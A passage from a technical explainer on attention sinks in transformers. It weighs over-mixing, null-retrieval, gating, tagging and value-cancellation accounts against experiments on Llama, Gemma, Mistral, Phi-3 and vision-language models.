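Output gates can replace most of the attention to the first token, so sinks probably serve to shrink what heads add to the residual stream. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* offers an explanation for why so many heads should add so little. Whenever a head averages over several tokens, their representations become a little more alike, and after dozens of layers a model could lose the differences it needs. The paper suggests that sinks slow this averaging.

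### How repeated averaging erases differences

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* compares over-mixing to stirring dollops of paint, which first form swirls and eventually turn into a single colour. In its extreme form, called rank collapse, all $n$ tokens of a text end up close to their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2} < \Delta$$

for some small $\Delta$. In networks made only of attention layers, this distance shrinks exponentially with depth. Real transformers have some protection, because the residual stream gives each token its own representation back after every round of averaging.

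Representational collapse is a milder problem that affects only the last two tokens. Their representations can become nearly identical when a text ends in a repeated token and the part before it keeps growing. Rank collapse implies representational collapse, since two vectors each within $\Delta/2$ of the mean are less than $\Delta$ apart, but the reverse does not hold.

### A bound on one token's influence

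The paper measures mixing by how much a small change to token $i$ in the input alters token $j$ after $L$ layers. It proves that

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{a}^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots\, \bar{a}^{(1)}_{k_1,i}, \qquad \bar{a}^{(\ell)}_{jk} = \sum_h a^{(\ell,h)}_{jk} + \mathbf{1}[j = k] .$$

Here $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change, $h$ runs over the heads of a layer, and the last term, which is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise, represents the residual stream. Each path is a route the change could take. At every layer, the change either stays at its current position or moves to a later position that attends to the current one.

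Attention to the first token contributes nothing to this sum. The first token attends only to itself, so no path that starts at a later token can pass through it. If every head puts 80% of its weight on the sink, a path with one jump keeps 20% of the weight it would have without the sink, one with two jumps keeps 4%, and one with three keeps 0.8%. A sink later in the text, such as a period, blocks less mixing because it has attended to the tokens before it and can pass their influence on.

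The sum grows with the number of layers and heads, and longer contexts should also increase mixing. The paper therefore predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

An upper limit on influence can fall without the real influence falling. With $C = 2$ and 32 layers, $C^L$ is about four billion, so the limit can be far above the real influence. The proof also treats the attention weights as constants, although changing a word changes its key and therefore the weights. For a head with an empty sink, part of this missing effect comes through the factor $1 - a_s$, which scales the head's output and changes with the total match $\log C_i$ at a rate of $a_s(1 - a_s)$. That rate is 0.25 when the sink holds half the weight and 0.01 when it holds 99%. The omission therefore matters least for strong sinks and most for partial ones, which are common in Mistral-7B.

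It is also unclear whether less influence is better. This kind of bound originated in research on graph neural networks, where researchers use it to study over-squashing, the loss of information from distant nodes. A small derivative there is a symptom of over-squashing. In a language model, a "not" early in a sentence likewise needs to affect what follows, so a sink that limits over-mixing can make over-squashing worse.

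### Changing one word in Gemma 7B

The most direct test changes "greatest" to "best" in a short passage about Shakespeare. Both versions have the same number of tokens, so they can be compared position by position. When the passage starts with BOS, the change has relatively little effect on Gemma 7B's representations of the other tokens. Without BOS, the effect spreads much further, and the attention maps of the heads shown in the paper become smoother.

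This result agrees with the over-mixing explanation, but null retrieval predicts it too. A dormant head that loses its sink has to spread its attention weight over tokens it would otherwise ignore. If "greatest" is one of them, replacing it changes the head's output. The test shows that a sink limits the effect of the change on other tokens, but not whether this is why models form sinks.

Removing BOS may also put Gemma in a state that never occurred in training. In the packing runs described earlier, a small model trained with BOS always in first position failed without it, and any change might spread more widely in a failing network. Fesser and colleagues found a related problem in vision transformers. For sinks with small values, setting the value to zero hardly changed the final representations, but removing the attention to the sink changed them much more. As in the cache tests, such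 damage does not show what the sink is for.

Removing BOS also tests different things in different models. In GPT-2, Ran-Milo and colleagues set the first token's embedding to zero without weakening the sink. Llama-3.1-8B keeps most of its sinks without BOS, so a change in one word should spread about as far as before if sinks limit that spread. In Mistral-7B, nearly all first-token sinks disappear without BOS, but the loss on short texts hardly changes, so it would be a better model to test than Gemma, provided that no period becomes the sink instead. Running the Shakespeare test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B would separate the effect of the sink from the effect of an unfamiliar input.

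A second test in Gemma used sums of increasing length, such as "Could you add these numbers 10+06+03". In the last layer, the token vectors were further from their mean when the prompt included BOS, and this difference grew with the length of the prompt. However, the distance depends on the size of the vectors as well as their directions, so doubling every vector would double the distance without making the tokens any easier to tell apart after normalisation.

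### Sink rates in larger Llama models

The Llama 3.1 family allows a comparison across model sizes. The paper raised the threshold from the usual 0.3 to 0.8, so a head counts only if it gives BOS more than 80% of its attention on average. The measurements cover the first 64 tokens of 170 texts.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 46% |
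| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78% |

These are percentages of heads, not of attention. According to the paper's introduction, almost 80% of the attention in the largest model goes to BOS, but the 78% in the table doesn't establish this. If 78% of heads give BOS at least 80% of their attention, BOS could receive anywhere from 63% to 96% of all attention.

The trend fits the prediction that larger models need stronger sinks, but depth, width and the number of heads all increase together, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. In absolute terms, the 8B and 70B models each have about 17 heads per layer below the threshold, and the 405B model has about 28. The 70B model has twice as many heads per layer as the 8B model, and practically all the additional heads are strong sink heads. These additional sink heads would help to limit mixing, because the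 bound adds up the weights of all heads. Null retrieval would also explain them if larger models have more specialised heads, each with a rarer trigger.

The sink rate can change while depth and context length stay fixed, as in the runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues with fewer, larger heads. Within a given model, the sink rate falls as the text gets longer, whereas a defence against over-mixing should be strongest on long texts.

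### Does dense attention make tokens more alike?

Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) show in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* that sinks do not necessarily limit mixing between tokens, contrary to an assumption of the over-mixing reading. They then test that assumption in trained models.

A simplified case shows why averaging over other tokens doesn't always make tokens more alike than attending to themselves would. Suppose that each token consists of a part common to all tokens and an individual part $\epsilon_i$, and that a head's value and output matrices together multiply their input by a number $w$. A token that attends only to itself then has an individual part of $(1+w)\,\epsilon_i$. A token that averages over many others keeps roughly $\epsilon_i$, because the other individual parts mostly cancel. With $w = 0.5$, averaging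 leaves the tokens more alike, since attending to themselves would increase their individual parts to $1.5\,\epsilon_i$. With $w = -0.5$, averaging leaves them less alike, since attending to themselves would halve their individual parts.

In most heads of Llama-3-8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral-7B, the average cosine similarity between tokens rises as attention becomes more uniform, as it would if $w$ were positive. In Llama-3-8B, the value and output matrices make tokens less similar. The trained attention weights bring the similarity back to slightly above its original level, and replacing them with uniform weights raises it considerably. The theory guarantees an increase for about half of the heads and a decrease for only a few. These results support the premise of the over-mixing reading, but the measurements cover one attention step at a time, not the cumulative effect over all layers.

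A head can also stop mixing without a sink if every token attends only to itself, since no information then moves between positions. Súkeník and colleagues found that 9.5% of heads in Gemma 7B, 6% in GPT-2 Medium and 0.6% in Llama-3.1-8B had at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal of the attention matrix, where tokens attend to themselves. If models only had to limit mixing, one might expect more of these heads.

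Their explanation is that weight decay penalizes sinks less than the diagonal pattern, in which each token attends to itself. The query and key matrices need only a single direction to send every query to one sink, but they must separate all the tokens to produce the diagonal pattern. In the simplest case, where the $n$ token vectors are at right angles to one another, the penalty grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ for a sink and to $n$ for the diagonal pattern. For 1,024 tokens, that is 32 units compared with 1,024. Gu and colleagues found that moderately strong weight decay increases the sink rate, which fits this explanation.

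A head can limit mixing without a sink by having each token attend to itself, but the token still receives an update. Attending to a sink with an empty value leaves the token unchanged. Súkeník and colleagues prove that when a head must copy earlier tokens at some positions and output zero at others, attending to such a sink is the only way to output exactly zero. The proof requires certain conditions on the geometry of the tokens, which they also find in trained models.

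### Sinks as gates and as a way to rescale

The factor $1 - a_s$ can take any value between 0 and 1, so Fu and colleagues treat it as a gate that each head sets for each token. They compare the heads of a layer to a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. In this view, null retrieval occurs when the gate is nearly closed because nothing matched. If several tokens serve as sinks, the gate becomes one minus the sum of their weights, as long as they all have small value vectors.

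Fu and colleagues found that the same few heads in their models were open on every dataset, so they added a training penalty for uneven use of the heads within a layer. In the 2-billion-parameter model with ordinary attention, average benchmark accuracy rose from 45.5% to 46.8%, and the open heads now varied between datasets. The penalty acts on how openness is distributed among the heads, not directly on how much they mix tokens in total, so the improvement suggests that it matters which heads stay open. A limit on total mixing would not by itself explain this. But the gain is modest, and total mixing may have changed too.

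Qiu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of rescaling from attention to normalisation. In the models they examined, a few fixed dimensions of the residual stream hold unusually large values for most tokens, which they call residual sinks. As with massive activations, a large entry makes normalisation shrink all the others. The learned gain for that dimension, which was as low as 0.004 in one model, then removes most of the large entry itself. If the entry accounts for a fraction $r$ of the vector's length and its gain is close to zero, the remaining entries keep at most about $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ of the usual output size, which is 44% for $r = 0.9$ and 14% for $r = 0.99$. An attention sink works similarly, with a large logit in place of the large entry and a small value vector in place of the small gain.

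To test whether models need this, Qiu and colleagues replaced normalisation with DynamicTanh, which squashes each entry separately. Training diverged at the usual learning rate. At a lower rate, the loss was 2.22 instead of 1.96, or about 30% higher perplexity. With gates both in attention and after DynamicTanh, the loss fell to 1.97.

The runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues described earlier weaken this conclusion. Their 7-billion-parameter model trained with DynamicTanh reached the same perplexity as the ordinary one and had more sinks. They used a learning rate of 0.0003, while Qiu and colleagues trained their ordinary model at 0.0043 and could train the DynamicTanh version only at 0.0005. Rescaling through normalisation may therefore mainly make fast training possible. Qiu and colleagues say they did not investigate why models need to rescale their updates. Failed lookups and over-mixing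 are both possible reasons.

### Compressed representations in the middle layers

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* connects sinks to the very low entropy of the matrix of token representations in the middle layers of many models. Low entropy here means that a single direction accounts for nearly all of the matrix's total squared length. The paper proves that massive activations cause this. If $M$ is the squared length of the BOS representation and $R$ is the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, the strongest direction accounts for at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total.

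The paper divides the network into three phases. Roughly the first fifth of the layers mix tokens broadly, the middle layers compress the representations while sinks limit further mixing, and the last 15% refine individual tokens. In Llama-3-8B, removing what the first feed-forward block adds to the BOS token kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of the usual drop to 0.02, and lowered the sink rate from at least 85% to zero.

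Compression in this sense can occur without over-mixing. Take 1,000 tokens of length 1 at right angles to one another, which is as different as they can be. Their matrix has an entropy of about 10 bits. Adding one BOS token of length 1,000 lowers it to about 0.02 bits, although the other tokens haven't changed. The low entropy therefore mostly reflects the size of BOS and is little evidence that the other tokens resemble each other. Sinks can also occur without compression. The paper reports models in which sinks persisted after the compression had gone, and models trained with other forms of normalisation have sinks without activations in the thousands.

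The mixing score, the average entropy of a head's attention weights, is a more relevant measurement. It falls from above 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers. But *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that the score doesn't distinguish sinks from other sharp patterns. A head that attends only to the previous token at every position has a score of zero, even though it moves content between tokens.

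Sink strength in the middle and late layers also varies between texts, while mixing in the early layers varies little. Network depth is the same for every text, so it can't explain this variation alone. We would expect the variation if heads go dormant on texts that lack their triggers.

### Where the readings disagree

The null-retrieval and over-mixing accounts can both be true, because null retrieval describes one head at one position, while over-mixing concerns the combined effect of thousands of such cases across the network. A head that attends to the first token because it has nothing to retrieve also passes on less information from other tokens. The two accounts conflict only as explanations of why training produces sinks.

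Fesser and colleagues point out that adding the same vector $v$ to every token leaves the distances between tokens unchanged, because $(x_i + v) - (x_j + v) = x_i - x_j$. A sink could therefore limit mixing with a value of any size, as long as all positions give it the same weight. This conclusion depends on measuring similarity by distance, because adding the same vector can change cosine similarity. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to both raises it to 0.96.

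The table lists observations that could separate the readings.

| Situation | Null retrieval | Limit on mixing | Gate or rescaling | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A match appears, with the same depth and text length | Sink weight falls | No reason for a change | Depends on the size of update needed | Sink weight falls in Gemma 7B's apostrophe head |
| The model has only one attention layer | Sinks form if lookups can fail | Little need for sinks | Sinks form if updates must differ in size | Strong sinks form in toy models |
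| The empty option gets a long value vector | Heads leave it | Heads may stay | Heads leave it | Heads leave the key bias |
| A head finds a match but needs only a small update | Little weight on the sink | No clear prediction | Part of the weight goes to the sink | A sink forms in a toy task that only requires smaller outputs |
| Training texts are short | At least as many sinks | Fewer sinks | No clear prediction | Almost none at 128 tokens in one study, 42% of heads at 256 in another |

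Sinks can form in one-layer models, where repeated mixing is impossible. Over-mixing might still add to the number of sinks in deep networks, and the best evidence for this comes from the runs with short training texts. To separate over-mixing from null retrieval, researchers could train models of different depths on a lookup task in which the requested item is sometimes missing, and vary the context length independently. If null retrieval causes sinks, the sink weight should depend on whether the item is present. If over-mixing causes them, the weight should also rise with depth and context length when the item is present.

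## Sinks that carry information

Some sinks seem to deliver either a label that lets later layers group tokens or a small correction to whatever else the head picks up. Other proposed functions of sinks, namely null retrieval, rescaling and limits on mixing, can all work even if the sink delivers nothing.

### Catch, tag, release

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, describe a mechanism that they compare to tagging fish. When a sink appears partway through a text, the tokens after it attend to it. Each receives roughly the same vector, the sink's value, which acts as a tag. The residual stream carries the tag forward, and a deeper layer can select all the tokens that have it.

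They demonstrate this on a small task. The input is a list of numbers with a separator somewhere in it, and the model must output the average of the numbers after the separator. The model has two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. Every token is a vector with two entries, one for its number and one for its tag. A number $x$ enters as $(x, -1)$ and the separator as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large.

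In the first layer, the logit between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. A number's logits for the separator and for another number are therefore

$$z_{i,\text{sep}} = s, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i x_j + 1 .$$

If $s$ is large enough, every number after the separator puts nearly all its attention weight on the separator. Numbers before the separator can't attend to it because of the causal mask. The value matrix drops the number and reverses the sign of the tag, so the separator's value vector is $(0, s)$.

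| Token | Before the first layer | After the first layer (approximately) |
|---|---|---|
| Number before the separator | $(x, -1)$ | $(x, 0)$ |
| Separator | $(0, -s)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| Number after the separator | $(x, -1)$ | $(x, s-1)$ |

In the simplest version of the second layer, the logit is the product of two tokens' tags. The last number then attends to each tagged number with a logit of about $(s-1)^2$ and to everything else with a logit of 0, so it averages the tagged numbers. For the list 0.4, 0.7, separator, 0.2, 0.6 and $s = 10$, the last two numbers get tags of about 9, so the logits are about 81 and 0. The model outputs 0.398, and the correct answer is 0.4.

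Zhang, Khan and Papyan prove that the output converges to the exact average as $s$ grows, whatever the numbers are. The theorem shows only that one set of weights succeeds by using the mechanism, though their abstract describes it as a proof that averaging necessitates the mechanism. A head that spread its attention evenly would also mark the right tokens, because only tokens after the separator can receive the separator's value. That mark would be weaker, about $s/i$ at position $i$, so it would fade along the list. The abstract of the revised version, *Attention Sinks* (2025), claims only that the mechanism can solve such a task and emerges through training.

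The first layer has to update every number after the separator, even though it looks like a dormant head on an attention map. The sink's value vector is $s$ times as long as the others, the opposite of value drain.

### Do trained models use such tags?

Zhang, Khan and Papyan first looked for the mechanism in Microsoft's open model Phi-3 Medium. On their example prompt, head 6 in layer 3 has two sinks. When they plotted the attention outputs along the few directions of greatest variation, the tokens formed groups according to which sink they attended to. The hidden states in layer 17 formed similar groups.

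The first result is almost automatic. If a sink has nearly all the weight, the head's output is close to the sink's value, so tokens will fall into groups whenever two sinks have different values. The second result is also weaker than it looks. The residual stream keeps what a layer adds unless a later layer removes it, so finding the groups 14 layers later doesn't show that any layer used them.

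Two sinks with the same value could not label different parts of a text. In Llama and Qwen models the values are probably very similar, because normalisation makes tokens with massive activations almost identical. The secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues studied also resemble one another, because feed-forward blocks in the middle layers turn several perpendicular directions into a single sink direction. Wong and colleagues report that these sinks compensate as the BOS sink weakens, which suggests that they take over its function rather than label anything.

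In the revised version of the tagging paper, Zhang, Khan and Papyan add probing experiments, which test whether a simple classifier can read information from hidden states. They report that the tags carry information such as whether a statement is true. To carry this information, a sink's value must depend on the text, unlike the nearly constant value of a first token. But a probe can detect differences too small to affect the model's predictions, and normalisation shrinks a sink token's original content without removing it entirely. Zhang, Khan and Papyan also found that tagging involves more heads in reasoning models and accounts for more of the variation in their hidden states.

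Zhang, Khan and Papyan compressed Phi-3 Medium by half with three methods of pruning, which means deleting some of a model's weights. OATS, which Zhang and Papyan had developed earlier, approximates each weight matrix by a sparse matrix plus a low-rank matrix, which is built from only a few directions. Wanda and SparseGPT have no low-rank part. When the researchers deleted the low-rank parts of the query, key and value matrices in one layer of the OATS model, the sinks in the head they examined disappeared. In another head, Wanda and SparseGPT removed a sink that OATS preserved.

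They then tested the compressed models on MMLU with zero to five solved examples in the prompt. All three did about equally well without examples. As examples were added, the OATS model outperformed the others by a growing margin, while the SparseGPT model did not benefit. We would expect this if tags help a model distinguish the examples. However, the low-rank matrices preserve much more than sinks, and any of it could matter for learning from examples. A cleaner test would leave the weights unchanged, swap the values of two sinks that belong to different examples, and check whether the model confuses the examples.

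Zhang, Khan and Papyan propose tagging to explain the sinks that appear later and depend on the text, not as an alternative to null retrieval at the first token. In the first version of their paper, they hypothesise that earlier accounts, in which the sink switches a head off or acts as a bias, are correct for the first token. The revised abstract also distinguishes the first token, a prompt-independent sink, from prompt-dependent sinks such as punctuation.

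*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that detects hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, from the highest average attention scores in each head. The classifier relies preferentially on sinks with large values. A model whose heads find nothing relevant may be more likely to make something up, but a classifier that detected this null retrieval should rely on sinks with small values. The result is a correlation, so it does not show that what these sinks deliver causes the hallucinations.

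### Small values that oppose the content

First-token sinks usually have short value vectors, but these also have a typical direction. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured both length and direction in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. Depending on the model, the median sink vector was 5% to 30% as long as a typical value vector in the same head. The median cosine similarity between the sink's vector and those of other tokens was between −0.1 and −0.2. Among the other tokens, it was about 0.1 in Llama and Mistral and 0.4 in Gemma.

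Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found much the same in Llama-3.1-8B, with about −0.2 between the sink and other tokens and about 0.2 among the other tokens. The other tokens' values therefore share a direction, and the sink's value points slightly away from it. They argue that many small attention weights on irrelevant tokens add up along the shared direction, and that the sink cancels some of this drift.

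To measure how much a token adds to a head's output $y_i$, they define its contribution weight as

$$c_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\, v_j \cdot y_i}{\lVert y_i \rVert^2} .$$

These weights sum to one, like attention weights, but a token that opposes the output has a negative weight. For the first token, attention weight alone explains 8% of the variance in contribution, compared with 45% for other tokens. The length and direction of the first token's value vector together explain 73%.

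A worked example shows how cancelling differs from returning nothing. Suppose content values have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with one another. The sink's value has length 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2 with each of them. If the head spreads the weight it doesn't give the sink evenly over many content tokens, their average value has length $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45.

| Weight on sink | Output along the shared content direction | Output perpendicular to it | Total length | Length if the sink were empty | Sink's contribution weight |
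|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0% |
| 75% | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 83% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 100% |
| 97% | −0.07 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 103% |

At a sink weight of 83%, the drift cancels exactly, but the head still adds a vector of length 0.15. The output vector is shortest at a sink weight of 75%, and above two thirds it is longer than it would be with an empty sink. Cunningham and Muça Cirone likewise show a head in Llama-3.1-8B whose output is shortest at a sink weight well below 100%. A strong sink of this kind replaces a faint average of the context with a small vector that is nearly the same for every text.

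This vector can be the largest part of what a head adds. For each head, Mudarisov and colleagues identified the token that most often had the largest product of attention weight and value length. It was the first token in about 51% of Gemma-7B's heads and 60% of Llama-3.2-1B's. In the other three models, at least half of the heads most often got their largest contribution from a token other than the first or current one.

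### Removing only the sink's value

Cunningham and Muça Cirone left the heads intact and scaled down only the first token's value in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. On 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens, perplexity rose steadily as the value approached zero.

This is evidence against the strict form of null retrieval, in which an empty value would work just as well. It also seems to conflict with the finding by Fu and colleagues that zeroing the first token's value barely reduces performance. The two results can both be true if the rise in perplexity is small, since a model's predictions can become slightly less certain without its answers getting worse.

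The sink's value may matter for reasons other than cancelling drift, and the experiment does not rule these out. Later layers have always received this nearly constant vector during training and may depend on it as a bias. It could even serve as a signal of how inactive the head is, because its length grows with the sink's weight. Cunningham and Muça Cirone support their explanation by showing that weak head outputs normally point away from the content values but lie among them once the sink's value is set to zero. That would happen in any head, because the output is then just an average of content values. Separate tests, one removing only the part of the sink's value that opposes the content and the other removing only the perpendicular part, would show which part the model needs.

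### High-norm patches and registers in image models

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues found that some patches develop hidden states with very large norms, much like sink tokens in language models. When they added registers, which are extra tokens that do not depend on the image, the high-norm patches no longer appeared.

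Zhang, Khan and Papyan think this fits the bias reading, since a register enters the model in the same state for every image. But attention can then write information about the image into the register, which could broadcast it. The late-layer broadcast sinks that Fesser and colleagues found in DINOv2 still act largely as a bias, since values from another image could mostly replace their own.

### Image tokens that borrow attention from the text

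A vision-language model passes image tokens and text tokens through the same language model, so an image token can compete with the first text token as a sink. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much attention each part of an image receives from the words of a question, in ten models from four families. It counts an image token as a visual sink if the token receives at least 100 times the average image token's attention and lies outside the object the question is about.

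Seven of the ten models had substantial visual sinks. The sinks hardly depended on the question, since most of the same tokens were sinks when the researchers replaced it with a generic prompt. In models whose layers can all attend to the whole input, the sinks' keys pointed in almost the same direction as the text sink's key. This similarity causes the sinks to receive so much attention. When the researchers gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91% to 97% of all attention within the image.

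The table shows measurements at the layer where visual sinks are strongest. The last two columns give the length of each contribution as a percentage of the full output's length. These percentages need not add up to 100%, because contributions can point in different directions.

| Model | Visual sinks' share of attention within the image | Length of visual sinks' contribution | Length of text sink's contribution |
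|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 11% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 13% | 52% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 3% | 38% |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 16% | 49% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 120% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 80% | 107% | 0% |

In the first four models, the visual sinks' value vectors are less than a tenth as long as the median image token's. The gap between the attention these sinks receive and what they contribute is smaller than it looks in the table, because the first column leaves out attention to text. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues changed the visual sinks' keys so that they no longer attracted attention, the text sink's share of all attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. The visual sinks had probably received about that much, and they contributed 3% to 16% of the output's length.

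This edit hardly changed the answers. Accuracy shifted by at most three percentage points, and next-token probabilities stayed almost the same. One reason is that a visual sink's value is about as long as the text sink's and points in a similar direction, with a cosine of 0.7 to 0.8. Moving attention from one to the other therefore leaves the head's output nearly unchanged, as prediction 3 requires. But the edit doesn't test whether the model needs the value both sinks share. The text sink's contribution is 38% to 66% as long as the whole output, so these heads could still be using it as a bias.

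The attention map changed much more than the answers. In these four models, the most-attended image token was never on the object in question before the edit, but was on it in 16% to 72% of images afterwards. The heads that attend to visual sinks are mostly different from those that find the object. Heads that give 80% of their image attention to sinks don't focus the remaining 20% on the object, which receives less attention than an average part of the image. These heads seem more likely to have a permanently different role than to lie dormant until the right object appears.

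Editing keys can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the information a sink carries. In Qwen3-VL-2B, which has only weak visual sinks, the edit created a new sink in layer 2 with nearly 1,000 times the average attention, and accuracy fell from 68% to 61%. Restricting the edit to the upper three quarters of the network brought accuracy back to 65%, about the same as in a second run of the unedited model. A drop in performance after suppressing a sink's key is therefore weak evidence that the sink carried information. The same caution applies to the audio-visual model that Yoo and colleagues studied, where removing whole heads with strong sinks sometimes lowered accuracy.

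### Gemma 4's exception

Most layers in Google's Gemma 4 attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. When the prompt contains a large image, the text sink is outside that window by the time these layers process the question. A few image tokens then receive most of the attention paid to the image, but their values are of ordinary size. As the table shows, these tokens supply essentially all of the output. Without their contribution, the output points in a very different direction, with a cosine of only 0.02 to 0.67 to the full output.

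Zhang, Martin and colleagues also shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted inside the window. Between 37% and 49% of the question's attention then went to the text before the image, and attention to the strongest image token fell by at least two thirds. They conclude that the image sinks replace a text sink that is outside the window. But most of the attention to the earlier text was spread across it, and little went to the text sink itself. The smaller image was also less detailed, which may have affected the result.

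Gu and colleagues' experiments on small sliding-window models did not settle where heads attend when the usual sink is outside the window. In Gemma 4, heads in this situation attend to tokens with full-sized values, whereas null retrieval predicts that they would attend to another empty token.

It is less certain that the model needs what these tokens contribute. On one benchmark, the key edit changed Gemma-4-12B's next-token probabilities much more than those of the other models, but on another it hardly changed them. The edit also did not remove the sinks, since the strongest image token's share of attention within the image only fell from 15% to 13%. The changes in the model's predictions are therefore weak evidence about the sinks, and the size of the sinks' contribution is better evidence.

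### Which sinks count against null retrieval

| Sink | Value | What happens without it | Null retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token in Llama-3.1-8B | Short, slightly opposed to content | Perplexity rises when only the value is removed | Holds approximately, but the value is not useless |
| Later sinks in Phi-3 Medium | Differs between sinks | Pruned models that lose sinks learn less from examples | Fails if later layers use the tags, which is untested |
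| Image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B and 4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral | Short, similar to the text sink's | Attention returns to the text sink and answers hardly change | Supported |
| Image tokens in Gemma 4's sliding-window layers | Ordinary length | The layer's attention output changes direction | Fails |
| Late-layer sinks in DINOv2 | Ordinary length | Final representations change considerably | Fails |

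It is hard to tell what a sink does from its position. In both Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, visual sinks fall on image tokens that have little to do with the question, but only those in Gemma 4 dominate their layer's output. The size of the sink's value vector distinguishes these cases better, but it must be compared with the head's whole output.
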